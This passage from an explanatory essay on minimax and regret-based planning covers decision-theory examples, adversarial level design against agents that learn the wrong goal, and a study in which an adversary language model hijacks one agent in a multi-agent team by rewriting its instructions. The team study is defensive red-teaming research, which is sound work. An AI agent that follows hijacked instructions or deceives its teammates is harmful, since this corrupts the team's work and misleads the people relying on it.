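The first inequality holds for the same reason as the ceiling on the guard's average loss. The designer doesn't need to know which wrong goal the mouse might learn or which levels it will meet. Conversely, any policy that stays within *ε* of the best possible average under every mixture of levels has a worst-case regret within *ε* of the minimum.

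The theorem still assumes that the opponent can build every level that could arise later and that the reward is correct in all of them. The second assumption may fail in rare levels, because a designer who hasn't thought of a situation is unlikely to have checked the reward there. If the program rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, no choice of levels would teach it to look for the cheese.

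The bound also weakens when the agent can't see which level it is in, because there may then be no policy with zero regret in every level. In the guard's game, the smallest possible worst-case regret is 2.25, which the guard achieves by protecting A three nights in four. If all the strikes fall on B, this guard loses 2.25 on average, although always protecting B would have prevented all damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a looser bound for such cases, which adds the difference between the smallest worst-case regret and the smallest regret achievable under the actual mixture. For this guard the difference is 2.25 − 0, so the bound is exact.

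### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested random and regret-based training in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. They also tested shares of 0 and 100 per cent. Their regret-based methods start from the same random levels but store those with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The simpler method can only reuse levels that have already come up. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

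Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. The usual estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers calculated the exact maximum with a shortest-path program, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Random training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Every version coped at 1%, and some at lower shares |
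| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Coped from about 1% | Coped at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Learned the wrong goal until about 10% | ACCEL coped at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than random training with estimated regret |

In Cheese in the Corner, the randomly trained mice that failed in distinguishing levels, where the cheese is away from the corner, still reached the corner reliably. They could find their way through a maze but had learned the wrong goal. The regret-based methods corrected this by making distinguishing levels much more common in training. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in these levels, so they stay in the store.

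Training for longer helped less than choosing better levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, random training slowly stopped producing the wrong goal, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces *ε*. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of random training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

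The researchers designed Cheese on a Dish to encourage the wrong goal by repeating the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and giving the cheese's position only once. When the input gave each position once, every method, including random training, was fairly resistant to the wrong goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which method better resists a strong pull towards the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how common such a pull is.

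Keys and Chests shows how regret-based training can fail. Each chest needs a key, and most training levels have few keys and many chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that goes after every key wastes time. The algorithm estimates regret using the highest reward earned so far. With so few chests, a mouse rarely earns a high reward by luck, so the algorithm underestimates the regret. As a result, ACCEL filled its store with the wrong levels, but it kept the right ones when it used the exact maximum reward instead of the estimate.

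Regret-based training also failed when the original levels included no distinguishing ones and the permitted edits couldn't create any. If the cheese always starts in the corner and the opponent can move only the walls and the mouse, no edit will reveal that the mouse is ignoring the cheese. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese as well, it kept the mouse from learning the wrong goal, even without distinguishing levels at the start.

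They also tried opponents that simply minimised the mouse's reward, and the problem from 2020 returned. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the stored levels, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary training levels. Mice trained this way performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Designing a team with a traitor in it

An opponent can also test the design of a system whose parts have already been trained. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents that share a task, such as planning a trip or writing software. One language model designs the team by choosing each agent's role, its tools and which other agents it can contact. A second acts as the adversary by taking over one agent and rewriting its instructions.

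The adversary sees the finished design, tries 25 attacks and reports the five that did the most harm. The designer then revises the team and the adversary attacks again. A design's score combines two ratings, one for the quality of its work when nobody attacks and one for its safety under attack. Another language model gives both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 50 runs.

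The table gives safety ratings for teams that began with standard defences, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. The ratings under attack are averages over the five strongest attacks.

| Task | Original team, no attack | Original team, under attack | Redesigned team, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
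| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The redesigned teams did their work about as well as before, or better. Many split a risky action among three agents, so that one requested it, another drafted it and a third approved it. An adversary who controlled one agent then had to deceive the others. Most teams stayed fairly safe when the adversary controlled up to three agents, even though the designer had prepared for only one.

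Preparing for a stronger adversary had a drawback, as it did for the traveller who allowed for too many failed roads. When the designer of the personal assistant prepared for three traitors instead of one, the quality rating fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while the safety rating rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

### The limits of a trained opponent

The "worst-case" attacks in Nöther and colleagues' tests are only the strongest that one language model found in 25 attempts. They report that further attempts rarely produced stronger ones, which shows that this model had nearly reached the limit of what it could find, but doesn't rule out better attacks. When a different language model attacked the redesigned coding team, the safety rating fell from 4.63 to 4.00. The ratings vary between runs, so part of the drop may be noise, but a second attacker can clearly find attacks that the first one missed.

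The same limit applies to every opponent that searches for harmful scenarios without checking them all. If it finds scenario *s*′ when testing policy *p*, then

*H*(*p*, *s*′) ≤ *W*(*p*),

so the worst-case harm is at least as large as the harm found, and may be much larger. Suppose an opponent is testing a guard who always protects B, but has only ever learned to strike B. It finds no harm at all, although a strike on A would do 9 units of damage. The four-legged robots' filter showed the same weakness when it met a new adversary trained to defeat it.

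A regret-maximising opponent has to find a level where the agent does badly and work out how much better another policy could do there. If PAIRED's antagonist is too weak to solve a maze, the algorithm treats the maze as unsolvable and the builder moves on, even if a better agent could have solved it. A harm-maximising opponent avoids the second task because it only has to measure the agent's reward, but it can't distinguish a hard level from an impossible one.

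Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate how an imperfect opponent weakens their guarantee. Suppose the opponent always finds levels whose regret is within *η* of the true worst case, and training gets within *ε* of the lowest regret that this opponent could report for any policy. That lowest figure is zero, because a perfect policy leaves no regret to find. The opponent therefore reports at most *ε* for the trained agent, and

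true worst-case regret ≤ regret found + *η* ≤ *ε* + *η*.

With *ε* = 0.02 and *η* = 0.05, the agent's average loss can't exceed 0.07 in any mixture of levels. But nobody can read *η* from the training record, because measuring it requires knowing the worst case that the opponent missed. If the cheese never leaves the corner in training, the opponent may find almost no regret even though the true worst case is close to 1. Then *η* is also close to 1, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

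Leike and colleagues made a similar point about their own tests, which can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. They recommended combining tests with other methods, including formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically. The race car's most cautious safety filter relied on a small-scale proof of this kind.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful about trained opponents because the progress that makes agents more capable should also make opponents better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. Better opponents should reduce *η* where the difficulty is in the search. They won't help if the designers have left the dangerous levels out of the opponent's reach or specified the wrong reward in them.

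## Whether to assume malice where there is none

Planning against an opponent needs no special defence when a real attacker chooses the scenario, or when the opponent is only a step in a proof. The disputed case is ignorance, as in Goldy's darkroom, where nobody wants to cause harm but the decision-maker doesn't know which scenario is true. The argument for assuming malice there has three premises:

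1. The decision-maker has no justified probabilities for the scenarios.
2. Without probabilities, the decision-maker should judge each policy by its worst scenario.
3. The scenario set includes every scenario that matters and leaves out the rest.

Therefore the decision-maker should act as if a malicious opponent chose the scenario.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because the minimax rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Wald's reason, that the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, supports only the claim about probabilities.

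### Can a decision-maker do without probabilities?

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which a person can hold without any record of past events. The economist John Harsanyi thought nobody can avoid having them. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a free choice between two bets, one paying $100 if candidate X wins the next election and the other paying $100 if X loses. Refusing both would be foolish, since they cost nothing. Someone who bets on X acts as if X's chance of winning is at least one half, and someone who bets against X acts as if it is at most one half. The example illustrates a theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising average utility under some subjective probabilities.

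The bet shows that people have to choose, but not that they base the choice on a single probability. Suppose the same person would rather bet $100 on a fair coin than on either election result. Whatever X's chance is, one of the election bets has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning, so no single probability fits this preference. A range from 40 to 60 per cent fits if the person judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. This person breaks one of the Bayesian conditions but can satisfy the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The theorem can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which conditions a rational person must meet.

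Harsanyi also claims that following the rule amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one. This isn't true of the guard, whose minimax policy is a best reply to a one-in-four chance of a strike on A. But Harsanyi is right that a decision-maker whose caution turns out to be foolish still faces the consequences, even if they never wrote down a probability.

A Bayesian with no record to go on still has to choose probabilities. The traditional answer, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) discusses the main objection, that the advice depends on how one divides up the scenarios. With one scenario for each site, the guard gives a strike on A a probability of one half and protects A. If the guard instead lists a strike on B as four scenarios,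 one for each wall it could come through, the probability of a strike on A drops to one in five. The average loss is now 2.4 if the guard protects A and 1.8 if it protects B, so the guard moves to B, although the danger hasn't changed. The minimax policy stays the same, because identical columns don't add a new worst case.

This is a good reason to distrust equal probabilities under total ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls went further and objected to using any probabilities that lack empirical support. But total ignorance is rare. Even a short record of strikes gives a guard some information, and the record's imperfection alone does not justify a rule that discards it.

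### A sure 3 against an average of 450

Even if the decision-maker has no probabilities, it doesn't follow that only the worst scenario should count. Sniedovich gives a table of payoffs, instead of harms, for four options in ten scenarios. The table below summarises it, with each option's largest regret in the last column.

| Option | Worst payoff | Payoffs in the other nine scenarios | Average of the ten | Largest regret |
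|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100 to 900 | 450 | 900 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 897 |
| Third | 1 | 100 to 900 | 450.1 | 800 |
| Fourth | 2 | 100 to 900 | 450.2 | 700 |

Someone who judges options by their worst payoff takes the second option, which guarantees 3. This choice looks bad even without comparing average payoffs, which a defender of the rule can dismiss because they treat the ten scenarios as equally likely. The fourth option yields 1 unit less than the second in one scenario and at least 97 more in each of the other nine.

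A better defence is that the example doesn't allow randomising. In Sniedovich's version of the game, the decision-maker commits to one option and Nature responds to it. If the decision-maker can choose among the first, third and fourth options with equal probability, the average payoff is at least 234 in every scenario. A minimax player who can randomise, as the guard can, would therefore also reject the sure payoff of 3.

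That defence fails against a smaller example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Sniedovich quotes. One option yields 100 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and a second option yields 1 under both. Randomising can only reduce the guaranteed payoff of 1, so the rule selects the second option. Arrow thought it unreasonable to give up a possible 100 for a possible 1 when Nature has no motive to prevent the larger gain. He added that no amount of evidence would change the choice. Unless the evidence is conclusive, someone who takes the first option whenever the evidence looks favourable will sometimes take it under the wrong hypothesis, which lowers the guaranteed payoff below 1.

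Savage's 1951 rule of minimising the largest regret works better in Arrow's example. The largest regret is 1 for the risky option and 99 for the safe option, so the rule selects the risky one. In Sniedovich's table, it selects the fourth option, which also has the highest average. But it ranks the first option, with an average of 450, slightly below the option that guarantees 3, because it too depends on only one scenario for each option. By 1961 Savage called the minimax theory "an acknowledged failure" as a way to remove subjective opinions from statistics.

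### What each rule gives up

A single example can make any rule look bad, so Milnor compared the rules by general conditions we might expect a good rule to meet. Each of the four best-known rules fails at least one condition.

| Rule | A condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Minimise the worst harm (Wald) | Adding the same harm to every policy in one scenario should not change the ranking |
| Minimise the largest regret (Savage) | Making another policy available should not change the ranking of the existing ones |
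| Treat scenarios as equally likely (Laplace) | Splitting a scenario into identical copies should not change the ranking |
| Weigh each policy's best and worst results (Hurwicz) | Mixing two equally good policies at random should not produce a worse one |

The guard example has already shown the first two failures. Because the flood did equal damage at either post, Wald's rule gave no reason to prefer A. Adding the option of laying sandbags raises the largest regret at both posts to 10, so Savage's rule gives no reason to prefer A either.

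Gustafsson adds a stronger condition: a policy should rank above another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Wald's rule fails this too. With the flood in the set, the worst-case harm is the same whether the guard stays at home or protects A, although protecting A prevents 9 units of damage if the strike falls there. Savage's and Hurwicz's rules also fail the condition.

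No rule can avoid every failure of this kind. Gustafsson proves it with three options, whose payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If only the first two options are available and 2a and 2b are treated as a single scenario, each option pays 2 in one scenario and 1 in the other, so by symmetry they are equally good. Splitting the second scenario and adding the third option shouldn't change that. The second and third options are also equally good by symmetry, since swapping scenarios 1 and 2b turns one into the other. The first and third must therefore be equally good. But the third pays more in scenario 2a and never pays less, so it should be better. A rule therefore has to give up at least one of symmetry, consistent ranking, indifference to splitting, independence of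 added options, and the stronger dominance condition.

Failing one of these conditions is therefore not enough to discredit Wald's rule. Its defenders can also cite Milnor's proof that it is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions. These include indifference to splitting and, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a taste for hedging by mixing equally good options. Suppose an option yields 1 in one scenario and 0 in another. If splitting doesn't matter, this is as good as an option that yields 1 in only one scenario out of a thousand. There are a thousand such options, one for each scenario, and choosing among them at random gives 0.001 on average whatever happens. The taste for hedging makes this random choice at least as good as the original option. Using more scenarios brings the average as close to 0 as we like, so the possibility of getting 1 adds nothing to the original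 option's value.

The argument is valid, but it assumes indifference to splitting. Anyone who thinks winning in 999 scenarios out of a thousand is better than winning in only one will reject that assumption.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that the axioms behind Wald's rule don't by themselves require anyone to focus on the scenario with the lowest payoffs. Suppose a firm's payoffs in a recession are always lower than its payoffs in a boom. One plan earns 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, while another earns 1 and 10. Wald's rule selects the second plan because its lowest payoff is higher. A rule that compares only boom payoffs selects the first, and it satisfies the same axioms. Puppe and Schlag prove that Wald's rule is the only one left if the possible payoffs in different scenarios overlap and the rule meets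 one extra condition.

### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's main example is a New Yorker who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Wald's rule selects New York because the worst result there is a poor job, while the worst result of choosing Chicago is death. It does so however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi calls it extremely irrational to let a choice depend entirely on a very unlikely event, and observes that the same reasoning would stop people from crossing streets or driving over bridges.

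One reply is that people know roughly how often planes crash, so this isn't a problem without probabilities. That reply is fair, but it limits the rule to problems where the decision-maker knows almost nothing about likelihoods.

The example also assumes that someone who stays in New York has no chance of dying soon. If we add a fatal road accident in New York, both jobs have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The rule is therefore overcautious when the list of scenarios is short and doesn't help us choose when the list is complete, much as the agent learned nothing from the sealed mazes.

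Harsanyi was criticising Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would occupy in it. Each person's place in the society is then a scenario. Rawls applied the worst-case rule, which judges a society by its worst-off member. Harsanyi objected with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The drug would restore one patient to full health and give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months. Under the worst-case rule, the cancer patient gets it. Harsanyi would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

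Harsanyi accepts that the worst-case rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argues that this happens only when those decisions are about as good on average as the ones that maximise expected utility.

### Adding one more catastrophe

The remaining premise is that the scenario set is right. Another of Sniedovich's examples shows how much depends on this premise. A planner chooses how well to protect a large public facility from natural disasters. The table gives the total cost in millions of dollars, including protection and any damage it fails to prevent.

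| Protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the planner considers only the first four scenarios, high protection has the lowest worst-case cost, at $6 million. Adding scenario 5 changes the choice to very high protection, at $12 million. The planner then pays an extra $6 million in each of the first four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth. Very high protection is cheaper on average than high protection only if scenario 5 has a probability above 6/7.

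Minimising regret is less sensitive here. It selects low protection without scenario 5, and a tie between low and medium protection with it.

Leaving out scenario 5 can also be a serious mistake, because a planner who expected to pay at most $6 million could end up paying $13 million. Deciding whether the scenario is too remote to include requires a judgement about probability. This creates a conflict within the argument, because a planner who really can't say that any scenario is less likely than another has no reason to include a severe flood and leave out a meteorite.

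A defender can answer that calling a scenario negligible requires much less knowledge than giving every scenario a probability. Physical limits, such as the greatest load that fits in a lift, can also help define the set of scenarios. These answers are reasonable, but a defender who gives them concedes that the planner knows something about likelihoods. The planner can use that knowledge more fully with a set of distributions, or with infra-Bayesian hypotheses that have separate prior weights, than with a list of included and excluded scenarios.

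Another approach starts from a best estimate of the scenario and measures how far the true scenario could be from it before a policy would violate some requirement. Engineers call this distance the radius of stability. With this approach, the planner doesn't have to fix the size of the scenario set in advance. But Sniedovich warns that the calculation ignores all scenarios beyond that distance, and that under severe uncertainty the planner has to justify both the starting estimate and the decision to consider only scenarios near it.

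### Reasons for caution without an enemy

The three-premise argument is a weak reason to assume malice in general, but there are better reasons to assume it in particular cases. One is irreversible harm, which later gains can't make up for. A Bayesian can allow for this by entering the loss at its full value. Suppose that, with high protection, scenario 5 did $700 million of damage instead of $7 million. Very high protection would then be cheaper on average if scenario 5 had a probability above 6/700, or about 0.9 per cent. The planner would only need to know that the probability was not well below 1 per cent.

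When the possible loss is that large, a rough estimate of its probability can therefore be enough to justify the minimax choice. If the probability were one in a billion, the same calculation would favour the cheaper protection.

Sniedovich suggests treating the extra cost of a minimax policy as an insurance premium. The comparison is helpful because the planner can then ask what the premium buys. If one strike in ten falls on A, the guard's minimax policy adds 1.35 to the average nightly loss and lowers the worst-case loss from 9 to 2.25. Very high protection for the facility costs an extra $6 million in most scenarios and lowers the worst case by $1 million. The guard's premium might be worthwhile, but the planner's is hard to justify unless scenario 5 is very likely.

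There is also a case for assuming malice even when the environment is well understood, because some processes find weak points without intending any harm. Water under pressure escapes through the weakest joint in a pipe, and the insects that survive a pesticide to breed are the ones it failed to kill. Many random attempts can have a similar effect. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, and 100,000 users each try an input at random, the chance that at least one of them hits the fault is about 99.995 per cent. The software that always sent the guard along the highest-scoring patrol route could likewise end up choosing routes whose scores were too high by mistake.

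In the pesticide and patrol examples, the scenario depends on the policy, as it does with a real attacker. Past frequencies can therefore mislead, and a malicious opponent may be a better model than a fixed distribution. But these processes can't find every weakness. Insects that evolve resistance to a poison still can't choose the day the sprayer breaks down. The modeller should give the opponent only the powers that the process has.

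Hansen and Sargent more modestly use the malevolent player to find out how fragile a policy is, by calculating how badly it could perform. Sniedovich agrees that these bounds on performance are useful but points out that someone still has to decide which policy is best, given the bounds and everything else known about the policies.

### A floor first, then the average

One way to decide is to limit the worst case and then choose the policy that does best on average within that limit. The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this in 1952. According to the abstract that Sniedovich quotes, they would consider only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount, and pick the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution guessed from experience.

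Suppose the guard guesses that one strike in ten falls on A. If the guard protects A with probability *x*, the expected harm is then 0.9 + 1.8*x*, while the worst-case harm is 9(1 − *x*) for any *x* up to three quarters. The guard should therefore make *x* as small as the limit on worst-case harm allows.

| Worst-case harm allowed | Probability of protecting A | Average loss if the guess is right |
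|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Allowing one more unit of worst-case harm lowers the average loss by only 0.2, so the guard has little reason to relax the limit without high confidence in the guess. If the guess were that half of all strikes fall on A, raising the limit from 2.25 to 3 would let the guard protect A every night and cut the average loss from 2.25 to 1.5, a full unit for each extra unit of worst-case harm. In both cases the limit holds even if the guess is wrong, because the guard uses the guess only to choose among policies that already meet the limit.

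Computer scientists have extended the idea to systems that run indefinitely. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) describes "beyond worst-case" synthesis, a way to automatically design a controller that guarantees a minimum result whatever the environment does and achieves a higher average result if the environment behaves as expected.

In their example, the controller earns a payoff at each step, and the designer wants a long-run average of at least 1/3 whatever happens and at least 3/2 under the expected behaviour. A cautious strategy always earns 1, which is too low for the second target. The strategy with the best expected result averages 54/29, or about 1.86, but earns nothing if the environment keeps making the least helpful move. The solution switches between them:

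1. Follow the strategy with the best expected result for a long block of steps.
2. If the average over that block is above 1/3, start another block.
3. Otherwise, follow the cautious strategy until it has made up the shortfall, and then return to the first step.

If a block earns nothing, a cautious phase slightly more than half as long brings the average back above 1/3, ignoring the few steps lost in switching. When the environment behaves as expected, a long block rarely falls short, so the cautious phases hardly affect the average. Brenguier and colleagues report that this method can guarantee any floor below 1 while bringing the expected average as close to 54/29 as the designer likes.

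This works because later payoffs can make up for earlier ones. A controller can't make up for a crash by driving carefully afterwards, so when harm is irreversible, it has to meet the floor at every step. The robots' safety filters apply this stricter requirement.

### Environments with aims of their own

An environment without malice may involve only chance or an unknown fact, or it may consist of other people or programs that pursue their own goals. Brenguier and colleagues call it a "bold abstraction" to treat the latter kind as fully hostile. The abstraction is still sound, because a strategy that wins against every possible behaviour also wins against self-interested behaviour. But the designer may wrongly conclude that a task is impossible.

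In one game, the controller can either let the environment move or take a route that leaves neither side able to succeed. If the environment moves, it can wait forever or let the work continue, which both sides need to reach their goals. The controller has no winning strategy against a malicious environment, because that environment would wait forever, but an environment pursuing its own goal would let the work continue.

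The weaker assumption is easy to write badly. If the designer only requires the controller to succeed when the environment achieves its own goal, the controller can satisfy the requirement by taking the hopeless route, because the environment then fails too. Brenguier and colleagues instead assume that neither side uses a strategy if another strategy does at least as well against everything the other side might do and better against something. This rules out waiting forever and taking the hopeless route, so the controller lets the environment move and both reach their goals.

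*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) allows for some doubt about the other player's motives. In the simplest version, the other player tries to minimise our payoff with probability *ε* and otherwise pursues its own interest, and we choose our best reply to this combination. An *ε* of 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium, and an *ε* of 1 gives the minimax policy. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium exists for every *ε*, but finding one is at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium, for which nobody has a fast general method.

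In the game of Chicken, whether to assume malice depends on *ε*. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. When the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, swerving gets −*q* on average and going straight gets 1 − 11*q*, so swerving is better once *q* is above 0.1. A malicious driver always goes straight. If *ε* is above 0.1, we should therefore always swerve, which is also the minimax policy. If *ε* is below 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which we swerve nine times in ten, as we would if the other driver were certainly self-interested. In this equilibrium, a self-interested driver goes straight just often enough to make *q* equal 0.1.

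A security game with three targets also has a range in which neither the ordinary equilibrium nor the minimax policy is best. The last column below gives the defender's average payoff against the most damaging attack.

| Probability that the attacker is malicious | Protect target 1 | Protect target 2 | Protect target 3 | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.314 | 31% | 47% | 22% | −3.06 |
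| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44% | 37% | 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 61% | 1% | 37% | −0.96 |

Ganzfried suggests using a larger *ε* in areas such as driving and national security, where a mistake about the other side could kill people. This is sensible if the payoffs leave out some of the harm. If they already include the deaths, raising *ε* counts them twice, because *ε* is supposed to measure how likely malice is. The method also needs an estimate of that likelihood, so it doesn't help someone who rejects all such probabilities. But it reduces the problem to a single number, and in Chicken the defender only needs to know whether that number is above or below 0.1.

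Sometimes a player loses nothing by planning for malice. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) compares what a minimax policy guarantees with what a player would earn in an ordinary equilibrium among self-interested players. In one example, two people each send a message over one of two lines. A message is worth 90 on the fast line and 72 on the slow one, but half as much if both people choose the same line. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each uses the fast line two times in three and earns 60 on average. A player who follows the minimax policy uses the fast line four times in nine and also earns 60 on average, whatever the other person does.

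In a game with two choices on each side, a minimax policy that is a mixture earns the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does. In the equilibrium, the other player's mixture makes both of our choices equally good, so every policy, including the minimax policy, earns the equilibrium payoff against it. The minimax policy earns the same amount against either choice, so it must always earn that payoff. Tennenholtz proves this for all such games, except those with tied payoffs or a choice that is never worth making.

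The result can fail when the minimax policy is a fixed choice. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the minimax policy guarantees 50 and the only equilibrium gives 52. The possible loss is also limited in some larger games:

| Situation | Share of the equilibrium payoff that a player can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Many senders, two lines, the slower at least half as fast | At least 8/9 |
| Many senders, two lines of any speeds | At least 3/4 |
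| Many bidders in a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid | About 37% |

Tennenholtz argues that such guarantees are especially attractive in computer networks, where machines can fail and a designer shouldn't rely on every participant behaving rationally. The auction shows that securing the guarantee can still mean giving up a lot.

The comparison also assumes that both sides choose at the same time, which matters in the example of the thief who preferred site B. If the guard and the thief choose simultaneously, the guard loses 2.25 on average in equilibrium, the same as under the minimax policy. The guard reduced the loss to 0.9 only by committing to a schedule that the thief could see.
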